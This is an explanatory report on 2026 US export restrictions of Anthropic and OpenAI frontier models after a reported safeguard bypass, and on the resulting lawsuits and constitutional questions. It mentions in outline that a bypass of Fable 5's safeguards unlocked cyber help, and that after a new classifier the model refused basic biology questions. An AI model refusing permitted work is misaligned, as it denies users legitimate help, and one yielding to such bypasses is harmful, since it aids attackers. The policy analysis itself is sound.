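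On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

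Officials could have had a sensible reason for this, even though Fable had the stronger safeguards. The approved users of Mythos 5 were known organisations with systems to defend, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable returned to the public on 1 July with an extra classifier, a small AI system that looks for and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Within days, some users complained that coding was more restricted and that Fable refused basic biology questions,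 according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. It knew it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

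The limited release began on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI suggested customers, and officials responded to the names (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the best path to a wider release within weeks. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

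On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared GPT 5.6 for general release, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the word "cleared" and similar terms, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*).

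The table shows who could use each model on the main dates.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| Late on 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic restored access | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations | Approved partners |
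| 9 July | The public | Approved US organisations | The public |

### The harm that officials described

Officials gave several reasons for the order against Anthropic. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In public, Sacks focused on the bypass. A person familiar with the matter gave a third reason, saying the White House suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this during the talks about Fable.

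All three worries could be genuine, but each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. A developer can respond to a bypass by improving its safeguards, but it needs better checks on customers to keep out spies.

The government had good reason to take the models seriously. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders had already used information from a data breach to get into the restricted Mythos model in April. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without its safeguards, so Fable might also be dangerous enough to justify government action if people could easily get past those safeguards (*Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Officials also had reason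 to hurry because Fable was already on sale to the public.

But officials published almost nothing that others could check. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of a bypass. The Harvard Law Review noted that even the letter became public through Bloomberg, on 16 June. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", but the review remains private.

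The main disagreement was over how much the bypass unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that administration officials feared it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says it allowed only routine defensive work.

Two outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Their views carry weight, but Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, and neither expert is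 known to have seen the NSA's review.

According to an unnamed source, the government acted on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" abilities. The public did get some evidence, but it came from OpenAI. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three versions "High" for cybersecurity risk, below OpenAI's top level, "Critical". The most capable version, Sol, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack without human help. An independent result from CAISI would have been more convincing, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model.

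### Whether the models added to what attackers already had

Anthropic tested eight other models on the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report, and all eight reproduced it. Five were older or smaller Claude models, two were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and one was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the government could not have kept that attack from anyone by blocking Fable.

Anthropic ran these tests itself while preparing to go public, and it had a strong interest in the result. The tests also covered only what Amazon had reported. A bypass that works on an easy task may work on a harder one that weaker models can't do. Anthropic says this bypass exposed no abilities specific to Mythos. CAISI or the NSA could have tested it on harder tasks, and even a one-sentence public result would have settled much of the argument.

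A common scale for judging bypasses would help too. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can use it for a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. The scale could help governments, but developers shouldn't be the only ones writing it, because a lenient scale would spare them from withdrawing products.

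The case for restricting Mythos 5 is stronger, since even Anthropic describes its abilities as unique, but only selected defenders had access to it. GPT-5.6 is also a less clear case than Fable. OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the Chrome browser, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had never offered Mythos Preview to the public. A short delay to test GPT-5.6's safeguards was therefore reasonable, even though OpenAI considered the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks.

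### Whether officials treated similar models alike

GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June, although it could reproduce the same demonstration as Fable. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't threaten national security because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. The distinction is defensible because a successful bypass of a stronger model could do more damage. It also fits the White House's request two weeks later that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6.

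The government threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, but it made a request to OpenAI. A senior official told Fox Business that the reason for the difference was Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A developer's behaviour can be relevant, since the developer controls the safeguards and has to fix them quickly. But some of the complaints were about manners and politics. One source said that Anthropic and the administration "just speak in different languages", and Axios reported that officials resented the company's choice of a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat".

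The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks said the dispute had nothing to do with the export order. His claim gets some support from the restriction on OpenAI, because that company had much better relations with the president. Transformer's report that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to help get Anthropic's models back online also supports it. The officials' own comments make retaliation hard to rule out, though the evidence doesn't prove it.

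Equal treatment could become even harder if the government bought shares in a developer, because it could then profit from restricting that developer's competitors. In July, Altman said that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake, according to Quartz (2026).

### What CAISI did before and after each decision

CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before the order, but the government hasn't published the results. If officials really approved Fable's release, CAISI probably hadn't found anything that alarmed them.

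Amazon's report was the new information that emerged between the release and the order, so officials had some technical evidence before they decided. But that evidence came from a company, and they had about a day to check it. The NSA was also not an ideal reviewer if, as the Post reported, it had wanted export controls before anyone found the bypass.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department assesses models, and named CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). His answer, as reported, doesn't show what CAISI had concluded or whether it had recommended the order. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not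 formally reviewed the order because such letters don't require it. Those departments normally help review applications for export licences, so the government skipped a check that might have caught a mistake.

CAISI became more involved after the order. Transformer reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that officials had found inadequate. CAISI hasn't published an assessment confirming this, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to present CAISI's view favourably.

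The government had seen previews of GPT-5.6 before the White House asked OpenAI to limit it, but it isn't clear whether CAISI had tested the model by then. CAISI evaluated it during the limited release, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and the public release came after the testing. This was more sensible than the sequence in Anthropic's case, because officials delayed a model while they tested it instead of withdrawing one that their colleagues had just tested.

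CAISI didn't make the decision. Altman said Lutnick, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval process, which he called a "collaborative back and forth". Transformer considered CAISI peripheral to the decisions on both companies. CAISI has not published a report explaining why GPT-5.6 was safe enough on 9 July but not on 26 June.

### Whether the limits matched the danger

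The order against Anthropic restricted access by nationality, but the bypass would have worked just as well for an American. A limit on foreigners made more sense as protection against Chinese or Russian intelligence services, but it also kept out allied governments that wanted to use Mythos to defend their networks. One analyst told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose.

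A narrower measure might have been possible, such as asking Anthropic to redirect all cybersecurity requests from Fable to a weaker model until the company fixed the bypass. People could have kept using Fable for everything else. When Fable returned, Anthropic did something similar by sending requests that the new classifier blocked to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Officials could reply that they had asked Anthropic to fix the problem and it wouldn't, but Anthropic disputes that.

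The conditions for lifting the order were also vague. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the bypass. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards nobody could get past, which many experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The government lifted the order after Anthropic blocked one technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

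Anthropic's promises went well beyond that technique. It offered the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, dedicated research teams and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. Early access and quick reports would help officials judge the next model. Free computing power is harder to connect to the bypass, and it would make the government's testers more dependent on a company they test. Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, so they may not have been a condition for getting its models back, although a company negotiating under an export order is not in a good position to refuse.

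The end of the formal order did not restore everyone's access to Mythos 5, and an informal restriction apparently remained. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving the model to more American and international partners, although it no longer needed a licence. Quartz reported on 9 July that only a narrow group of American organisations had access.

OpenAI's limits were more closely tied to testing and ended soon after testing did. But they covered the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, as well as Sol. Restricting all three may have been justified, because OpenAI gave them the same cybersecurity rating. The government did not publish its criteria for approving customers, so a rejected hospital or bank can't know what it would have to change.

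### The debate over de facto licensing

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model, and the president's June order disclaimed any such requirement. Critics say the government has created a licensing system anyway by restricting individual companies and leaving others to conclude that they need its approval before releasing a model.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, has described an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". He had argued in May, on a podcast with two legal scholars, that the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to require testing before release (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?*).

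The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes a similar argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It says the government now decides which standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them first and when the public can have them, although no single step created this system. It warns that a president could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, but offers no evidence that this has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

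The White House responds that companies cooperate voluntarily and make their own release decisions. The best test of this claim is what would happen to a company that refused. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Lutnick wrote that he had helped to "approve" Fable. Anthropic defended itself by saying that the government had approved Fable before the release, which suggests that the company already considered approval important.

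On this evidence, the critics are right about a few of the most capable models in the summer of 2026, whose developers needed the government's consent in practice, whatever it was officially called. This conclusion doesn't extend to the whole industry, because officials said they were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos. No company is known to have refused a request like the one to OpenAI, so nobody knows how the government would have responded to a refusal.

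The objections from OpenAI and Anthropic also call for some caution, because both companies lose sales when they have to delay a model and both were exploring or preparing public share sales. Altman's description of a friendly exchange may reflect his wish to stay on good terms with officials who will review his next model. But neither company opposed government involvement altogether. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

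Several of the critics want something similar. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure, allow companies to go to court and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. TheZvi thinks a well-designed system of advance permission for the most powerful models is necessary, or soon will be, but fears that an improvised one will reward companies with good connections. Under a formal system, a company could demand reasons and appeal, but it might also wait months for permission, whereas Fable was back in less than three weeks. The government would also find it easier to restrict models routinely.

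By mid-July the administration was preparing to go further and decide which organisations could get early access to future frontier models, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). One said that the companies would need explicit approval for each partner, and another said that the White House would make these decisions through its Gold Eagle clearinghouse. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

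If the report is right, the government would choose which companies get to fix their software first, and being chosen would be worth a great deal. American officials can't control foreign developers in the same way. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. CAISI and AISI soon found it well behind the best American models in a simulated attack on a company network, so restricting American models could still give defenders some extra time. But Sacks was worried enough to write, "This is how you lose the AI race," even though he had supported the order against Anthropic.

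## Contesting a restriction in court

A company or customer that thinks officials have restricted a model unlawfully can ask a court to cancel the restriction. In the United States, the main arguments are that officials had no legal power to act, that they didn't follow a fair procedure, and that they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judges have considered all three in Anthropic's dispute with the War Department. No court is known to have ruled on the export order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

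### Legal authority and the Legion case

Legion LegalTech, a start-up and Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, challenged the export order before Anthropic did. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases, and some of its developers live in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop officials from enforcing it.

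Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under export law, mainly because using a model over the internet isn't an export. It also argues that a model's answers are "informational materials", like books and films, which Congress has largely exempted from economic sanctions. The Harvard Law Review notes that the export law Commerce cited has no equivalent exemption.

Companies that challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel an unreasonable or unauthorised decision. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this review. A judge can still stop an agency that violates a clear legal limit, but such a violation is much harder to prove. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this stricter standard to a textile company in China that was trying to get off an export blacklist, and the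 company lost. Legion may therefore need to show that the law clearly excludes remote access, and not just that Commerce's reading is the weaker one.

Legion must also show that the government caused its loss. That should be fairly easy, because Anthropic shut off Fable in response to a written order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes the complaint, which alleges that Anthropic "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences".

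The timing is a bigger problem, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and judges normally dismiss a case when there is nothing left to cancel. They make an exception if the government stops voluntarily but could easily start again. Legion could point out that the head of the export bureau told Congress in July that he still had "tools" to limit models. The government could reply that nobody knows whether Legion would lose access a second time. No ruling has emerged, and it isn't clear whether Legion is still pursuing the case.

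### Fair procedure and the supply chain label

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure, or "due process", before it takes away someone's liberty or property. In national security cases, the D.C. Circuit has generally required officials to warn an organisation before labelling it a danger, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. It applied this rule in 2001 to an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had listed as a terrorist organisation, and in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Officials can act first and explain later only if they have a specific reason for urgency.

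The War Department gave Anthropic no such chance before labelling it a supply chain risk. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would either label it a risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

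The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth wrote on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the label | A 2010 law on sensitive military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
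| Early decision | The judge blocked the label on 26 March | The court refused to suspend the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained her ruling in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. If officials had shown Anthropic the memo first, the company could have corrected the mistake.

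The department then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the department had no reason to hurry, because it decides when to install a new version. It also tests every version before using it, and the memo didn't explain why those tests would miss a hidden flaw. So officials declared a technical danger without consulting the test results that could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

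The export order in June has some of the same weaknesses, since Anthropic says it received only spoken evidence. Officials had a better claim to urgency, though, because Fable was already on public sale. Urgency might excuse the lack of a hearing on 12 June, but not a failure to provide written evidence over the next 18 days. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that Commerce publish a description of the threat, the steps needed to address it and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses.

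Winning on procedure alone may not end a restriction. In the Iranian and Hesai cases, the D.C. Circuit left the labels in place while officials repeated the process properly. Lin cancelled Anthropic's label because she found it also violated the 2010 law itself, which is about sabotage by an "adversary".

### The retaliation claim

Anthropic also accused the government of punishing it for criticism. To win, it had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could then defend itself by proving it would have done the same without the speech.

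Lin found strong evidence of retaliation. Officials announced the punishment a day after Dario Amodei publicly explained Anthropic's refusal. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and the memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

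The government replied that the dispute was about contract terms, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had stayed silent. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years, while the department gave it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Her ruling still lets the department choose another supplier, and only bars officials from turning that choice into a government-wide punishment.

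The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a national security risk.

### The Washington ruling and what remains open

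The D.C. Circuit viewed the same dispute differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology to be the secretary's job. In April, the court had contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

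Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those concerns are reasonable but apply to every large AI model. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind. The only remaining reason to treat Anthropic differently is distrust of the company, and the courts disagree about how closely to examine that distrust.

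Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points, although Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

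The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

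For now, the two rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded from government work. The Washington decision supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's decision rejected the much wider bans on civilian agencies using Claude and on contractors doing any business with the company. The government had appealed her temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. No later decision on the appeal has emerged.

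### Whether a model is speech

The retaliation claim is about what Anthropic said, so it would work just as well for a company that made trucks. A more ambitious argument would protect the model itself. It has three premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Computer code, or what a model writes, is protected expression.
2. Blocking a model's release is a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it takes place.
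3. Safety does not justify the ban.

The best-known legal support for protecting code is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed the kind of export licence required for selling weapons. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write and read source code to share ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials had no firm deadline for deciding on a licence and that no judge could review a refusal.

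*Bernstein* is a weak precedent because the appeals court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech, but one added that the government has more freedom to regulate what a program does than what it expresses.

The case is also a weak precedent for a service like Fable, because Bernstein wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic keeps its model's weights secret. Even if a developer did publish its weights, they would be billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation, and the *Bernstein* majority stressed that it was not protecting all software.

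The model's answers are easier to defend as speech, because people read them. The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' right to receive information, so a user might have a claim even if the model has no rights. Opponents can object that no person chose the words. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A developer could answer that it shapes the output through training, as a newspaper's editor shapes articles that others write. That argument seems persuasive when a model writes an essay or a political leaflet, but not when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because the break-in is an action rather than speech.

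### Whether blocking a release is a prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because the public never gets to judge the forbidden expression. The Fable order looks like a prior restraint, since it stopped millions of future answers and officials hadn't shown that any would be illegal.

Officials could argue that they restricted a model because it was a dangerous tool, not because of the ideas it expressed. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, even though this also stopped it selling books. In 2002 the Court ruled that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without the special safeguards that apply to censorship, because the permit rules did not depend on what people planned to say.

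How well this objection works depends on what officials tested. If they blocked a model because its agents could take over a power station, they would be regulating conduct. If they blocked it because a jailbreak made it explain how to attack a power station, the danger would come from the content of the answer, and the comparison with a park permit would be weaker. If they blocked it because it failed a test of its political content, they would be censoring opinions.

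### Whether safety can justify the ban

Even a prior restraint can be lawful if the danger is serious enough. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. A developer would argue that if the danger of printing real military secrets didn't justify stopping newspapers, a disputed bypass doesn't justify stopping a chatbot.

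But courts have said the government may block publication in extreme cases, such as reports of troopship movements in wartime. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. A model that gave reliable help with a biological weapon would resemble the bomb article more than the Pentagon Papers.

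Much would depend on how strictly the judge reviewed the order. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the usual levels of review in cases about compelled disclosure. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. The Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data and found that the law was not aimed at any message.

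The TikTok decision makes it more likely that a court would allow a short, narrow restriction on a model with serious hacking capabilities. It gives less support to the Fable order, because Congress passed the TikTok law after long debate, whereas Commerce wrote a private letter in a day. The Fable order also stopped foreigners from using the model for harmless tasks such as homework. The speech argument therefore seems strong against a ban based on a model's opinions but uncertain against one based on a well-documented danger.

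### Applying Freedman to an 18-day suspension

If a restriction counts as censorship, the Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* sets the procedure officials must follow. Maryland required cinemas to get every film approved by a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and a court convicted him even though the state admitted the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Maryland's procedure lacked three safeguards.

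| Safeguard | Maryland's film board | The suspension of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A decision within a short, fixed time | The board had no deadline | The order had no end date and lasted 18 days |
| A quick ruling by a judge | The exhibitor had to sue, and an earlier case took six months | A customer had to sue, and the order ended before any known ruling |
| The censor must prove its case | The exhibitor had to show that the board was wrong | Commerce didn't have to prove anything to a judge |

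The suspension fails all three *Freedman* requirements. It was short compared with Maryland's delays, but officials had set no limit, so Anthropic could not know how long it would last. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied *Freedman* to customs officers who seized obscene pictures, giving the government 14 days to go to court and the judge 60 days to decide. By that measure, Commerce should have been in court by 26 June, four days before it lifted the order.

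*Freedman* also allows officials to preserve the status quo briefly while a judge considers the case. This helps the government more with GPT-5.6, which wasn't yet available to the public, than with Fable, which was already on sale.

Commerce's best reply is that *Freedman* was about films, while export controls are about dangerous goods. If judges accept that, the Constitution doesn't require the three safeguards for AI models. Congress could still adopt them, because whether or not a model is speech, officials have little reason to hurry or admit a mistake when delay hurts the other side.

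### Informal pressure

Officials can avoid much of this law by asking instead of ordering. The Supreme Court first dealt with the problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" publications, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Court found that its notices were censorship. It allowed four publishers to sue, although the distributor never did.

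In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing someone's speech. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. It said she hinted to one insurer that she would overlook other violations if the insurer cooperated. To tell persuasion from coercion, lower courts look at the official's words, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether anyone mentioned consequences. The NRA got no damages from Vullo, because an appeals court later gave her immunity, finding that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

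The White House is not known to have threatened OpenAI when it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6. But Lutnick, who took part in the discussions, had used his export powers against Anthropic two weeks earlier. A company in OpenAI's position could infer the consequences of refusing without being told. A judge could find coercion on these facts, but only if someone brought a case.

OpenAI had little reason to go to court, since it wanted the same officials to approve a wider release. A hospital left off the list might have wanted to sue, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would make that difficult. In that case, two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to delete posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they could not sue for an order against the officials. They had not shown that government pressure, rather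 than the platforms' own rules, had caused particular deletions, or that such pressure was likely to harm them again.

A hospital kept out by the limits OpenAI agreed to would face the same questions. OpenAI had also suggested customers, so nobody outside could easily prove whose decision excluded the hospital, and the limits soon ended. So if a company complies "voluntarily", it won't sue and its customers may be unable to. Legion is in a stronger position than such a hospital only because Commerce made its demand to Anthropic in a letter.

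Officials should have to record any request to delay or narrow a release, with the reason and the name of the person who made it. A customer could then show who caused the delay, and Congress could see how often officials made such requests. Banning private requests would be a mistake, because evaluators need to tell developers about dangerous flaws before criminals hear of them.

### Challenging a decision of the European Commission

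Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, remarked that the Pentagon dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. The main way for a company to contest a Commission decision under the AI Act is to ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to cancel it. The company must normally do this within about two months, and it can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an important procedural rule, violated EU law or misused its powers for a hidden purpose. The last argument, which companies rarely manage to prove, resembles Anthropic's retaliation claim.

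European procedure protects developers better than the American export rules do at the start of a case. Before restricting a model under the AI Act, the Commission must state its exact grounds and, except in an emergency, give the developer at least ten working days to respond.

After that, the developer may wait a long time, because a lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision and the General Court often takes more than a year to rule. The court's president can suspend a decision within weeks or months, but only if the company shows that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and judges usually consider lost revenue reparable. A customer like Legion would find it hard to sue, because it would have to show that the decision affected it individually and not just as one customer among many. No developer has yet had reason to use these procedures.

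### What a statute would need

Congress could give officials a clear power to restrict a dangerous model and give developers a fair chance to contest the restriction. A good law would first require officials to give written reasons that name the harm, the finding that supports their claim, the legal power they are using and what the developer must do to end the restriction. In an emergency, officials who couldn't produce these reasons the same day could have three days to do so. Requiring written reasons at the start would also prevent the kind of change in argument that Lin found in the Pentagon case.

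Every restriction should also lapse after a fixed period, such as the 14 days allowed in the customs case. To extend it, the government would have to prove in court that the danger was real and that a narrower measure wouldn't work. The law should let affected customers take part in the proceedings, in case the developer chooses not to fight the restriction to stay on good terms with officials.

The judge should have to decide quickly, perhaps within 30 days. Courts can work this fast. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after a judge first stopped *The New York Times* from publishing. Congress would also have to remove the exemption that now protects export orders from ordinary review. Otherwise, Commerce could keep sending private letters and ignore the new procedure.

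Under these rules, Fable might not have returned much earlier than it did, because Commerce could have kept it offline until 26 June without going to court. But Anthropic would have had written reasons by 15 June, and officials would have had to defend the order before a judge or let it lapse.

Secret evidence is the hardest part of contesting a restriction. The government may lose a case in which the danger is real if judges see only what officials are willing to publish. But if judges also read secret evidence that the developer can't answer, they may accept a mistake in it. A law could require an unclassified summary for the developer and let a lawyer with a security clearance read the rest. In a 2012 case about a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, a federal appeals court ruled that officials should have considered such measures.

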